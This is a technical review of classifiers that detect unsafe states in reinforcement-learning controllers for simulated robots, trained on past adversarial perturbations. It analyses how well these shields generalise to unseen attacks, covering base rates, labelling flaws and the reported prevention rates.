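# Detectors of unsafe controller states trained on past attacks, and how they fare against new ones

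## Unsafe states, attacks and what a detector must do

A detector of unsafe controller states is a classifier that runs beside an automatic controller and labels the machine's current condition safe or unsafe. The controllers discussed here come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each one, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to collect more reward over time. These controllers can make a simulated robot walk or hold a simulated jet level, but well-chosen disturbances can make them fail even when the disturbances are quite small.

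One defence uses those failures as training data. Engineers attack their own controller, keep the runs in which it failed, and train a detector on them. When the detector fires, a second controller, called the fallback policy, takes over. The detector and fallback policy together form a shield around the original controller. It is unclear how far this protection extends, because an attack that the engineers never ran may push the machine into conditions unlike any they recorded.

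### A walking robot and its specification

*Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector of this kind for a humanoid robot in PyBullet, an open-source physics simulator. The robot's state is its full physical description at one instant, including the position, orientation and velocity of its joints. Its observation is the data its sensors deliver, which may differ from the state. In this example, the state has 47 dimensions and the observation has 44. An action is one set of motor commands. The controller, also called a policy, is the trained function that maps the current observation to an action.

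*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a loop between the controller and its environment. At every time step, the controller receives an observation and returns an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. The resulting sequence of states is a trajectory. For the humanoid, one simulated trajectory lasts 1,000 steps.

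This loop does not guarantee safety. The humanoid's controller is rewarded for staying upright and moving forward, and it can get a high average reward even if the humanoid sometimes falls. Engineers therefore write a separate safety specification, a condition that every state must satisfy. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank whose level must never drop below one litre. For the humanoid, the body's height z must stay above 0.78.

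A height threshold also gives a safety margin, z − 0.78, which is positive while the specification holds and negative when the robot violates it. A trajectory's margin is the lowest value at any step, so a run in which the robot walks well for 999 steps and dips to a height of 0.70 once has a margin of −0.08.

### Violation, pre-failure and unrecoverable states

Suppose the robot catches a foot. Its body is still at a height of 0.95, but it leans forward, and the controller's next few actions will not correct the lean. A different controller would take a long step and stay up. A moment later the body is at 0.85 and moving so fast that no command the motors can carry out will stop the fall. Then it passes 0.78. (The intermediate heights are made up.)

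At 0.95 the robot is in a pre-failure state, where it still satisfies the specification but its present controller will go on to violate the specification. At 0.85 the state is unrecoverable, because no controller could avoid a violation. Below 0.78 it is a violation state. An unrecoverable state that still satisfies the specification is also a pre-failure state, since the present controller can't avoid a violation either.

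An alarm is useful if it comes in a pre-failure state that some other controller could still recover from. Once the state is unrecoverable, or the violation has happened, the alarm is correct but too late. Xiong and colleagues mention an unrecoverable state in which a robot's forward momentum will make it fall whatever the shield does. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge, when nothing abnormal has happened yet.

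Control theory defines these ideas precisely. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the failure set, where failure has already happened, from the backward reachable tube, where it has become inevitable. The tube consists of every state outside the safe set. A state is in the safe set if some controller can keep the system out of the failure set forever, against every disturbance the model allows. The safe set is also commonly called the viability kernel, as in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

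*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor* (2021) computes the unrecoverable states backwards from the violation states. It collects the states from which no control can guarantee avoiding a violation over the next k steps, then lets k grow without limit. Practical computations often stop at a finite horizon, as *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) does. In all of these works, "inevitable" means that no control can guarantee avoiding a violation under the worst disturbance the model permits. If the model permits stronger disturbances, more states count as unrecoverable. A robot that gets one shove and no further disturbance can recover from some states that the worst-case definition counts as unrecoverable.

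Violation states depend only on the specification. Unrecoverable states also depend on the dynamics, such as motor strength, mass and friction, and Qadri and colleagues warn that a constraint learned under one set of dynamics does not simply carry over to another. Pre-failure states depend on the controller as well. If the humanoid's controller is retrained, a lean that used to end in a fall may now end in a long step, which would make a detector's old labels wrong even though the robot and the specification are the same.

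Even when some controller could recover from a state, the fallback policy may not be able to, because it is one particular trained function with its own weaknesses. Ten steps after an alarm may be enough for an ideal controller to act but too few for the fallback policy.

### Where an attack enters the loop

An attack is a disturbance that a person or search program chose because it makes the controller fail. It can enter through the physical world, the sensor readings or the motor commands.

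Xiong and colleagues study attacks that move the physical state. They take a state along an ordinary trajectory, shift some of its variables by at most a small amount ε (0.001 for the humanoid), and let the controller continue from there. They compare such a shift to a bump in the ground or mild turbulence around an aircraft. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes related attacks, in which some adversaries inject forces chosen according to the current state and others search for the worst physical parameters. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, consider an attacker who rearranges objects before the run begins, but only into arrangements that could have arisen in normal operation.

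In these cases the sensor readings are still accurate, and a displaced body shows up in the detector's input as long as the sensors cover the variables that moved. A slippery floor is harder to detect because friction may not appear in any sensor reading, so the detector can register it only through its effects over several steps. Detection also depends on when the shift happens. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, distinguish a shift that comes before the controller picks its next action from one that comes between the choice and its execution. With the later shift, the controller chose its action for a situation that no longer exists, and a detector that read its input at the same moment as the controller also has outdated information.

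An attack on the observation does not move the robot itself. Schott and colleagues point out that it affects what happens next only if the false reading changes the controller's action. Such attacks are difficult for a detector that uses the same sensors, because it receives the same false numbers. It may raise an alarm when the robot is walking normally, or stay silent when the robot is falling but the readings look normal. A separate sensor that the attacker cannot reach would help. A record of recent readings might also help, because a jump in height without a matching velocity looks suspicious. But attackers usually keep each falsification within a small bound, so the record may contain no visible jump.

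Finally, an attacker can alter the action. For example, the controller outputs a steering angle α, but the wheels receive α plus some error. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes two standard models. In one, a corrupted action replaces the intended one with a fixed probability. In the other, the machine carries out a blend of the two. The paper also notes that researchers have studied attacks on actions less than attacks on states. In *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe that attacks on actions can often bypass defences that inspect perception, and that minor deviations can add up over time to a serious failure.

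At the moment of an action attack, the state and the observation are both still ordinary. The detector's input changes only when the body starts to respond, a step or more later, unless the detector also receives a record of what the motors actually did. If the attacker alters commands between the shield and the motors, then even after a correct and timely alarm, the attacker can overwrite the fallback policy's commands as easily as the original controller's.

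### Recall, false positives and the base rate

Three numbers describe how well a detector separates unsafe cases from safe ones. Recall is the share of unsafe cases that it flags, the false positive rate is the share of safe cases that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are unsafe. If safe cases become more common, recall and the false positive rate stay the same because each is calculated from one class, but precision falls because it depends on both. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives an example with 20 cases and a classifier with a recall of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.4. The classifier's precision drops from 0.6 with ten positives and ten negatives to 0.33 with five positives and fifteen negatives.

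Real unsafe states are much rarer than one in four. As an illustration, we can assume that the humanoid's detector has a seemingly good recall of 95% and false positive rate of 5%, and that either 2% or 0.38% of 10,000 cases are unsafe.

| | 2% unsafe | 0.38% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe cases | 200 | 38 |
| Unsafe cases flagged | 190 | about 36 |
| Safe cases | 9,800 | 9,962 |
| Safe cases flagged | 490 | about 498 |
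| Precision | about 28% | about 7% |

The two base rates are the shares of simulated runs of Xiong and colleagues' humanoid that ended in a violation, one under a guided attack search and the other under random disturbances. They count runs rather than states, and the share of unsafe states in normal use would presumably be lower still. The recall and false positive rate are invented. The table therefore illustrates the arithmetic and does not estimate any real detector's precision.

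With recall r, false positive rate f and base rate b, the general formula is

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

When the base rate b is tiny, precision depends mostly on the false positive rate f. At a base rate of 0.38%, raising recall from 95% to 100% lifts precision only from 6.8% to 7.1%. Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 0.5% instead lifts precision to about 42%.

Computer security researchers recognized this problem early. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a site that logs a million records a day, twenty of which come from two break-ins. With a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000, even a system that caught every break-in would have only two thirds of its alarms be genuine. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, wrote that the fallacy was still in effect and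 that the field did not clearly understand what a low false alarm rate entails.

Because a controller runs for many steps, even a low false alarm rate per step can produce false alarms in many runs. As an illustration, if the rate were 0.1% per step and steps were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 1,000-step run would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Independence is unrealistic because neighbouring states resemble each other, so false alarms tend to cluster. More runs would then pass without any, but the average would still be one false alarm per run.

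False alarms do different kinds of harm in the two fields. Axelsson worried that a human operator would learn to ignore alarms. A shield has no operator, and each false alarm switches the robot to a fallback policy designed to keep it upright rather than move it toward a destination. A modest number of false alarms may be tolerable if the robot walks nearly as well under the fallback policy as under the original controller, but the same number could ruin the task if the fallback policy makes the robot stand still.

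The three numbers also don't show when the alarm came. If each case is a whole run, a detector that fires in every failing run has perfect recall, even if it always fires too late for the robot to recover. If each case is a single state, a detector can miss half the pre-failure states and still prevent every failure, as long as it flags one state in each run early enough.

### What "unseen" can mean

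Xiong and colleagues want a shield that also stops "unseen attacks", meaning attacks the detector was not trained on. The phrase covers several situations, some much harder than others.

The mildest kind of new attack comes from running the same search method again to find new disturbances. The resulting states differ in detail from the training data but come from the same source. This is the case where an ordinary test on held-out data fairly predicts how the detector will perform.

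A held-out attack is one whose kind the engineers deliberately left out of training. They might train on shoves to the body and test on falsified readings, or train on attacks found by one search algorithm and test on attacks found by another. This introduces a distribution shift, a difference between the cases in training and the cases in use. The size of the shift depends on what counts as a kind. Two search algorithms that both look for small shoves may find much the same stumbles, which makes the test hardly harder than one on fresh attacks.

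There is a decent argument that a detector of unsafe states should also work on attacks held out of its training. Axelsson divides intrusion detectors into those that look for signatures of known attacks, which have trouble with unknown ones, and those that flag anything unusual. A detector trained on past attacks resembles the signature type, except that it learns what the robot's state looks like before a fall, not what the attacker did. If most falls pass through the same forward lean, it makes little difference whether a shove or a corrupted motor command caused it. The argument fails if a new attack makes the robot fall in a new way, such as sideways, or if the attack falsifies the detector's input.

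A new task or hazard changes what the labels mean. If a wall is put in front of the humanoid and a rule against hitting it is added, a state in which the robot strides at a height of 0.95, which was safe under the height rule, may now be a pre-failure state. Data about falls contain no examples of this, however many falls the engineers collected, and the detector may not receive the distance to the wall as an input.

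In an informed attack, the attacker searches while the detector is in place and can exploit its errors. The attacker may have full access to the detector's parameters, which Schott and colleagues call the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only try attacks and observe the results. The search algorithm can be the same one that produced the training data. The attack is still informed, because a candidate now counts as a success only if it also gets past the detector and the fallback policy.

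Average recall is a poor measure of how well a detector protects against an attacker who can try many states. If a detector catches 95% of pre-failure states and an attacker tries twenty of them, drawn independently at random, the chance that at least one goes unflagged is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. An attacker who searches with any guidance should do better.

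## How a detector is trained from successful attacks

Xiong and colleagues' method assumes that engineers cannot look inside the controller or write down the machine's equations of motion. They can only put the simulated machine into a state, let the controller run, and record what happens. They train the detector on thousands of these runs, then use it to help train the fallback policy, leaving the original controller unchanged.

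One of the simplest test systems is an inverted pendulum, a rod that has to balance on its pivot. Its state is the rod's angle and angular velocity, both of which must stay between −0.5 and 0.5 throughout a 200-step run.

### Turning the specification into a margin

The safety margin lets a search for failures compare two safe runs by how close each came to failing. Xiong and colleagues turn each condition of the form "a is less than b" into the number b − a, just as the humanoid's height rule became z − 0.78. When the specification joins conditions with "and", they take the minimum of these numbers, since all the conditions must hold. When it joins them with "or", they take the maximum, since only one must hold.

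For example, the one-legged Hopper robot must keep its height z above 0.8 and its pitch p below 1, so its margin is min(z − 0.8, 1 − p). At a height of 1.1 and a pitch of 0.9, the margin is min(0.3, 0.1) = 0.1. *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper that used the same conversion, includes an example with "or". A quadcopter with less than 30% battery must stay below 3 metres, so either the battery b is above 0.3 or the height h is below 3, which gives a margin of max(b − 0.3, 3 − h). With 20% battery at 2 metres, the margin is max(−0.1, 1) = 1.

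The only logical connective in the pendulum's specification is "and". As long as the angular velocity stays well inside its limits, the margin at each step is 0.5 minus the size of the angle, and the margin of the run is the lowest of these. A run in which the angle peaks at 0.46 has a margin of 0.04, while a peak of 0.52 gives a margin of −0.02, which is a violation.

Taking a minimum causes a problem when the conditions are in different units. The specification for the simulated F16 jet keeps the angle of attack between −0.1745 and 0.7854 radians and the altitude between 0 and 45,000 feet, so the margin for the angle never exceeds about 0.48. If the engineers take the minimum of the raw numbers, as the definition implies, the altitude has no effect on the overall margin until the jet is within half a foot of the ground. The margin would then be almost useless for guiding a search toward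 runs that are close to a crash.

### Searching for failures near safe runs

The search goes along a safe trajectory and looks, around each state, for a shift within the bound ε that makes the controller fail.

The PyBullet robots have no stated range of acceptable states, so Xiong and colleagues chose ε themselves. They started at 0.001, ran 1,000 simulations with random shifts for every available controller, and raised ε in steps of 0.0005 until every controller had failed at least once. This gave 0.001 for Hopper and Humanoid, 0.0075 for the four-legged Ant and 0.02 for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. The bound therefore reflects how fragile these controllers are and has no direct connection to how far a bump would move a real robot. For the pendulum and the jet, they used the benchmark's allowed range of starting states, which is ±0.3 in both variables for the pendulum.

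Each state requires 40 simulations started from points around it, the first ten chosen at random and the other thirty by Bayesian optimisation. A 1,000-step trajectory therefore requires 40,000 simulations.

Bayesian optimisation finds the lowest or highest point of a function when each evaluation takes a lot of time or computation. Here the function takes a starting state and returns the margin of the run that follows. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes the method as a surrogate model, which estimates the function from the points tried so far, and an acquisition function, which uses that estimate to choose the next point.

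The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process. For each untried start x, it gives a predicted margin μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) that measures the prediction's uncertainty. The model assumes that nearby starts have similar margins, so the uncertainty grows with distance from the starts already tried. At those starts, the uncertainty is zero if the simulation has no noise.

The acquisition function in this case is expected improvement. Let m be the lowest margin found so far. A new start with margin f(x) improves on it by m − f(x) if that is positive, and otherwise by nothing. Expected improvement is the average of this quantity under the surrogate's prediction. Frazier writes it for maximising; with the sign reversed for a search for low margins, it is

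EI(x) = (m − μ)·Φ((m − μ)/σ) + σ·φ((m − μ)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density.

Suppose the lowest pendulum margin so far is 0.04. The surrogate predicts a margin of 0.03 for one candidate start, with a standard deviation of 0.005, and 0.06 for a second, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The expected improvements are about 0.0100 and 0.0115, so the search simulates the second start, even though its predicted margin is worse than the best found so far. This is the right choice for finding attacks because the second start has about a 12% chance of a negative margin, while the prediction for the first is six standard deviations above zero. The search then adds the result to its data, updates the surrogate and chooses again.

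Ghosh and colleagues point out that a standard Gaussian process assumes a smooth function, but taking minimums and maximums creates kinks. They fit a separate Gaussian process to each condition and combine the predictions afterwards, whereas Xiong and colleagues fit one to the margin of the whole run. The humanoid has only one height condition, so there is nothing to separate, but kinks can still arise because the lowest point of a run may jump from one step to another.

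The guided search nevertheless produced a larger share of failing runs than random shifts did for all 20 combinations of machine and controller. The gain varied a lot. On the pendulum, the share rose from 0.03% with random shifts to 8.72% with the guided search, but for one of the three Hopper controllers it rose only from 1.71% to 1.97%.

Machines with many state variables need an extra step. Frazier notes that most successful uses of Bayesian optimisation involve at most about 20 variables, and the humanoid's state has 47. Xiong and colleagues therefore search twice. After searching over all the variables, they train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to separate the safe runs from the unsafe ones. They rank the variables by how much splitting on each one helps the trees separate the two classes. For the humanoid, they keep the top 20%, nine variables, and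 repeat the search while shifting only those.

The ranking reflects only the failures that the first search found. If a fall depends mainly on an ankle velocity that rarely mattered in the first search, the second search will hold that velocity fixed and will probably miss the fall.

### Labels, detector and fallback policy

Under the labelling rule, every state in a run that stays safe counts as safe. If a run ends in a violation, every state after the successful perturbation counts as unsafe. The table applies the rule to two made-up pendulum runs with slightly different starts, using limits from the benchmark.

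| Moment | Run A: angle | Margin | Label | Run B: angle | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.24 | 0.26 | safe | 0.27 | 0.23 | unsafe |
| Step 20 | 0.39 | 0.11 | safe | 0.43 | 0.07 | unsafe |
| Peak | 0.46 | 0.04 | safe | 0.52 | −0.02 | unsafe |
| Step 60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | safe | 0.24 | 0.26 | unsafe |

Run A is safe at an angle of 0.46 because the pendulum has reached its peak and stopped moving outward. Run B is already unsafe at 0.43, since its pendulum is still moving outward. A threshold on the angle alone could not reproduce these labels, so the detector has to learn which combinations of angle and velocity lead to a violation.

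In the last row, if the simulation continues after the violation, run B's pendulum swings back toward upright. The rule still labels this state unsafe, although the controller may be able to balance the pendulum from there. This problem doesn't arise for the PyBullet robots because their simulation stops at the first violation, so nearly every state labeled unsafe comes before the failure.

Xiong and colleagues then train a classifier on the labeled data. For Hopper, they use a random forest of 100 trees, each up to 50 levels deep. For the other machines, they use a neural network with three hidden layers of 128 units. The network's input is the observation, not the full state. The detector computes one score for "safe" and one for "unsafe" and outputs the label with the higher score. Engineers can add a constant to one score to make the detector label states unsafe more or less often.

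The fallback policy then learns by reinforcement learning in the same simulated environment, with a different reward. At each step, the reward is the safety margin, plus 1 if the detector classifies the state as safe. The margin alone would signal a fall too late, because a humanoid that has begun to fall may still be well above the height limit. The added 1 disappears as soon as the detector classifies the state as unsafe.

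This design passes the detector's mistakes on to the fallback policy. If the detector wrongly classifies a region of pre-failure states as safe, the fallback policy earns full detector reward for steering the robot there. The margin does little to discourage this because it is still positive in those states. The detector and the fallback policy may therefore fail in the same states, even though each should back up the other.

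The reward also trains the fallback policy in a narrow skill, bringing the robot back to states that the original controller can handle. Xiong and colleagues made the detector fire more often and found that too many interventions made Hopper and Humanoid less safe. They explain that the fallback policy may not be safe when it runs the robot by itself.

The shield checks the state at every step, so control returns to the original controller as soon as the detector stops firing. Xiong and colleagues took this arrangement from Alshiekh and colleagues, who compute their shield in advance from the specification and a simplified model of the environment. They do this by solving a game in which an opponent controls the environment and tries to force a violation. The resulting shield overrides an action only if that action could endanger safety, and it comes with a guarantee as long as the model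 covers everything the real environment can do. Xiong and colleagues' learned shield needs no such model and can run on a humanoid, but it has no guarantee.

### What an "unsafe" label means

An unsafe label means that this particular controller, left alone, went on to violate the specification before the simulation ended. That is the right information for deciding when to hand control back to the original controller, but it is less useful for deciding when to take control away, because it doesn't show whether the fallback policy can still help.

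Xiong and colleagues measured how strongly the labels depend on the controller by testing unsafe states found for one Hopper controller on Hopper controllers trained with other algorithms. Of the unsafe states found for the controller trained with PPO, 98% also made the A2C controller fail, but only 13% of those found for the A2C controller made the PPO controller fail. If engineers trained a detector on attacks against the A2C controller and then switched to the PPO controller, 87% of the starting states labeled unsafe would be harmless to the new controller. The dependence varies between robots. Unsafe states found for any one Ant controller made each of the other Ant controllers fail at least 78% of the time, while those found for HalfCheetah controllers transferred less often.

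The labels also mix recoverable and unrecoverable states. In a failing humanoid run, the first step gets the same label as the last step before the robot passes the height limit. At the first step, the robot is at most a thousandth of a unit from a state on a safe path, but by the last, probably nothing could prevent the failure. A detector that learned to recognise only the late part of each fall would still get many of the labels right.

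There is reason to expect this kind of error. Two humanoid runs can start near the same state, differing by at most 0.002 in any variable, and only one of them ends in a fall. The states right after the two starts then get opposite labels, even though the runs drift apart only later. The detector's task is therefore hardest just after the perturbation, when an alarm would leave the most time to act, and easiest just before the fall, when it would leave the least. Xiong and colleagues report that the whole shield prevents a violation in 91.9% of attacks on the humanoid, but this figure doesn't measure how early in a run the detector fired.

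A smaller flaw is that a safe label only means nothing went wrong within the simulated time. The last states of a 1,000-step run therefore count as safe even if the robot would have fallen at step 1,001.

The unsafe class contains only failures that the search found. Expected improvement directs the search toward the lowest margin near each state, so after finding one bad fall, the search isn't directed toward other kinds of fall with less negative margins. Forty simulations are also very few for a nine-dimensional neighbourhood. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that they trained both the detector and the fallback policy only on states from earlier attacks, and they give this as one reason they can't guarantee the detector's accuracy.

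Other designs define safety by what would happen under a different controller. *RECREG* (2026) trains a backup policy to be as safe as possible and defines the safe set by what that policy can achieve, which comes closer to separating recoverable from unrecoverable states. It contrasts this with Recovery RL, an earlier method that learns to estimate the danger under the combined behaviour of the task policy and the recovery policy. Unlike the labels of Xiong and colleagues, both methods take into account that a backup or recovery policy is available when they set the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

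### Failures of weaker, earlier agents

Examples of failure can come from a controller's training as well as from a search for attacks. A controller fails many times while it is learning, and the training program can record those failures without running extra trials. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, used them to predict where the finished controller would fail.

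The finished controllers that Uesato and colleagues studied failed too rarely for a predictor to learn from. The typical humanoid controller fell about once in 110,000 runs, after fewer than 300,000 training runs. They also recorded each run only as a failure or a success, so a search could not be guided by how close a run came to failing. Earlier versions of the same controller failed much more often, so they trained the predictor on runs from those versions. Each example paired a starting condition with its outcome, and included how far training had progressed and how much random noise the training program had added to the actions. They left out the beginning of training, when the controller fell all the time, and kept the last 200,000 humanoid runs.

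Failures of weak controllers can be used to train a detector for strong ones if the difficulty of a starting condition is largely the same for both. In the simplest case, the probability of failure is a product g(x)·h(θ), where g is the difficulty of the start x and h is the fragility of the controller θ. If a weak controller fails 100 times as often as a strong one, its runs provide the failures needed to learn g 100 times as fast. An error in h hardly matters because it scales all predictions for a given controller by the same factor, which doesn't change their order.

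Uesato and colleagues searched for failures of the finished controller by drawing 10,000 random starting poses, running the controller from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeating this until the humanoid fell. They tested five agents in each of two domains. In the median case, the search took 33 humanoid runs, compared with 110,000 for random testing. In a driving simulator, it took 5 runs instead of 1,000. Even counting the 70 minutes spent training the predictor, the humanoid search was 61 times faster than random testing.

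They also tried repeating the starts that had caused failures in training, most recent first. This took a median of 10,000 humanoid runs to find a failure. One of the five agents had learned to handle all of those starts, so repeating them found no failures, even though the agent still fell from others. The predictor did better than this replay, which is decent evidence that it had learned something general about difficult poses, although all the new poses came from the same distribution as the old ones.

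The humanoid predictor estimates risk by taking a weighted average of the outcomes of the 32 most similar training examples. A small constant pulls the estimate toward one half when none of the examples is close, so the predictor assigns a substantial risk to an unfamiliar pose. This feature would also be useful in a run-time detector, because an ordinary neural network classifier lacks it and may assign a very low risk to a strange state.

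The method assumes that earlier agents fail in ways related to the final one, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it would not be enough if the failures looked nothing alike. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked how far old labels still apply by rerunning the starting conditions from three systems' recorded training runs with each system's final agent. The outcome changed in 2.0% of cases for a parking car, 7.9% for a humanoid and 10.0% for a self-driving car in the DonkeyCar simulator.

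Those figures look low because most of the recorded runs were successes. The final agent passed 71 of the old parking failures, 439 of the humanoid ones and 227 of the DonkeyCar ones, or roughly 60%, 60% and 40% of the recorded failures that Xu and colleagues retried. Changes in the opposite direction were also common. On the humanoid, 406 recorded successes became failures, nearly as many as the failures that became successes. A steadily improving agent would not produce that pattern. Either the starts from which the agent fails changed during training, or many of these starts are borderline and chance decides the outcome.

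So the individual labels were often out of date, but the overall pattern held up better. Xu and colleagues measured how well several predictors ranked the failures, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which equals the failure rate for random guessing. On the humanoid, where the failure rate was about 0.07 for both the old and new outcomes, a simple neural network trained on the old labels scored 0.153 against the old outcomes and 0.149 against the new ones. The network was a weak predictor, but the outdated labels hardly lowered its score.

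Uesato and colleagues picked the riskiest starting conditions from a random sample. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, instead changed the starting conditions step by step to raise the predicted risk, and found 50% more failures. Xu and colleagues caution that such searches often begin from recorded failures and may just reproduce them, and that earlier evaluations counted these repeats as new failures.

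All of these predictors score a starting condition before a run begins. To use one as a detector, engineers would have to train it on states from the middle of runs and give it a fallback policy. Its labels would still describe past controllers, so they would be less exact than labels from attacks on the finished controller. But they would come from a range of controllers and from starts that nobody selected for having the lowest margin, so they may include kinds of failure that a narrow attack search would miss.

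### An adversary trained to cause violations

In *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani get their unsafe data from an adversary that operates the machine itself. Their system, AdvEx-RL, first trains this adversary by rewarding it for breaking the safety rules. In a maze, for instance, the adversary learns the quickest way to hit a wall.

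Training the adversary also produces a critic, a function Q(s, a) that estimates the total future penalty for violations if the machine takes action a in state s and the adversary chooses every action after that. The critic serves as the detector. Before the ordinary controller's action takes effect, the shield computes Q for that action. If the value exceeds a threshold, a separate safety policy chooses the action instead. Rahman and colleagues set the threshold for each environment by trying different values.

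The safety policy is trained to behave as differently from the adversary as possible, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is zero when two policies choose actions with the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart. A policy can differ from the adversary and still choose bad actions, so the training objective also favours actions with a low estimated cost.

The critic assigns a high cost when the worst controller would fail from a state. This is nearly the opposite of unrecoverability, which means that even the best controller would fail. Suppose an agent is moving along a corridor, one step from the wall. Its own controller would pass without touching the wall, so the labelling rule of Xiong and colleagues would mark the state safe. The critic may give a high cost even to going straight ahead, because its estimate assumes that the adversary takes over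 one step later and turns into the wall. The threshold has to be set to allow for such pessimistic estimates.

In return, the detector does not depend on the ordinary controller. Engineers could retrain that controller or give it a new goal, and the critic's estimates would remain as valid as before, provided the machine, its surroundings and the safety rules stayed the same. This would be an advantage for the Hopper controllers, where only 13% of one controller's unsafe states also made another fail.

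The theoretical argument for AdvEx-RL rests on strong assumptions. One is that the adversary has explored the environment enough to be optimal. If it missed a way of failing, that failure would be rated safer than it is. Another is that every state has some action that leads to a safe neighbouring state, which rules out unrecoverable states. That is plausible for a slow agent steering around obstacles but false for a humanoid that is already falling.

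Rahman and colleagues tested AdvEx-RL mainly in a maze and two navigation tasks, and also in a set of environments called SafetyGym. They compared it with seven other methods while random or adversarial changes corrupted the agent's actions. In some tests, they also made the environment's dynamics vary ten times as much as in training. AdvEx-RL kept a safety score above 75% and a combined score for safety and progress toward the goal above 80%, clearly outperforming the other methods.

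The safety score is the share of the maximum run length that passes before a violation, so a run that hits a wall at step 90 of 100 scores 90%. An average of 75% could mean that a quarter of the runs failed immediately, or that every run failed three quarters of the way through.

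## Attacks run again on the defended controller

In 2020, Xiong and colleagues tested their shield on 20 controllers for nine simulated machines. Fifteen drive PyBullet robots. The other five balance the pendulum, keep safe distances in platoons of four and eight cars, fly a helicopter with 28 state variables, and hold the F16 jet level.

There are two measures of protection. The prevention rate is the share of attacks on the original controller that no longer end in a violation once the shield is on. The second measure is how many fewer unsafe states the whole search finds when it is repeated with the shield in place than it found on the original controller. The table gives a range for machines with several controllers, and its two failure columns describe the controllers without a shield.

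| Machine (controllers) | Failures, random shifts | Failures, guided search | Prevention rate | Fewer unsafe states found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (3) | 0.41–1.71% | 1.97–5.27% | 91.4–97.9% | 28.0–48.2% |
| HalfCheetah (6) | 0.36–4.40% | 4.68–14.54% | 88.2–97.9% | 34.5–67.3% |
| Ant (5) | 0.17–5.79% | 1.26–14.83% | 82.6–96.0% | 66.2–94.0% |
| Humanoid (1) | 0.38% | 2.00% | 91.9% | 22.9% |
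| Pendulum, platoons, helicopter (4) | 0.00–0.72% | 0.26–8.72% | 100% | 94.7–100% |
| F16 (1) | 0.01% | 2.60% | 96.4% | 96.7% |

The guided search made the humanoid fail about five times as often as random shifts did. For the helicopter, 40,000 random shifts produced almost no failures, so random shifts alone would have provided hardly any examples to train a detector on. But the percentages count failing runs, many of which may be near-copies of each other, because the search keeps trying starting points close to the worst ones it has found.

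The Ant controller trained with the A2C algorithm has the lowest prevention rate, 82.6%. Xiong and colleagues write that the rates for the PyBullet robots go up to 100%, but none of the 15 rates in their table for these robots is above 97.9%. Only the four classical control tasks (the pendulum, the two platoons and the helicopter) reach 100%.

### Why the new search still finds failures

The two measures differ most on the humanoid. The shield stopped 91.9% of the attacks on the original controller, but the new search found only 22.9% fewer unsafe states. Averaged over the 15 PyBullet controllers, the prevention rate is 93.3% and the reduction is 59.3%. A high prevention rate doesn't predict a large reduction, since the correlation between them is about −0.2, which is hardly different from zero with only 15 controllers.

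A 22.9% reduction lowers the humanoid's failure rate under guided search from 2.00% to about 1.54%, which is still four times the unshielded humanoid's failure rate under random shifts. With 40 simulations around each of 1,000 states, that rate means roughly 600 failing starts near a single trajectory, and an attacker needs only one. The same calculation gives about 350 for the Ant controller trained with SAC, where the reduction was 94%.

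One explanation for the gap is that the search adapts to the shield. The attacks used to measure the prevention rate exploit weaknesses of the original controller, and the shield learned from attacks of that kind. The new search includes the shield in every simulation, so expected improvement directs later tries toward starts where the shield works badly. A few small regions that the shield misses could then account for many of the failures found.

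The shield may also cause failures. If the detector fires while the robot is walking normally, control passes to a fallback policy that may be worse at keeping the robot up. The prevention rate doesn't count such failures, because it includes only starts from which the original controller would have failed anyway. Xiong and colleagues don't report running the original controller, without the shield, from the newly found states. If it stayed safe from a state where the shielded controller failed, the shield caused that failure.

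They name unrecoverable states and distribution shift as reasons their shield has no guarantee, but they don't estimate how many of the remaining failures each one explains. For the humanoid, unrecoverable starting states probably explain only a small share. Each attack begins within 0.001 of a state from which the original controller keeps the robot upright, so a start that no controller could save would have to lie right at the edge of the recoverable region. The robot seems more likely to become unrecoverable during the run, after the detector fires too late or the fallback policy responds badly.

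Distribution shift can occur even if the attacker changes nothing. The detector's labels describe what happens when the original controller runs alone. Once the shield is on, control alternates between two policies, and the robot passes through postures that neither the original controller nor the attacks on it would have produced. Engineers could add the shielded robot's failures to the training data and retrain, perhaps several times, but the 2020 results come from a single round.

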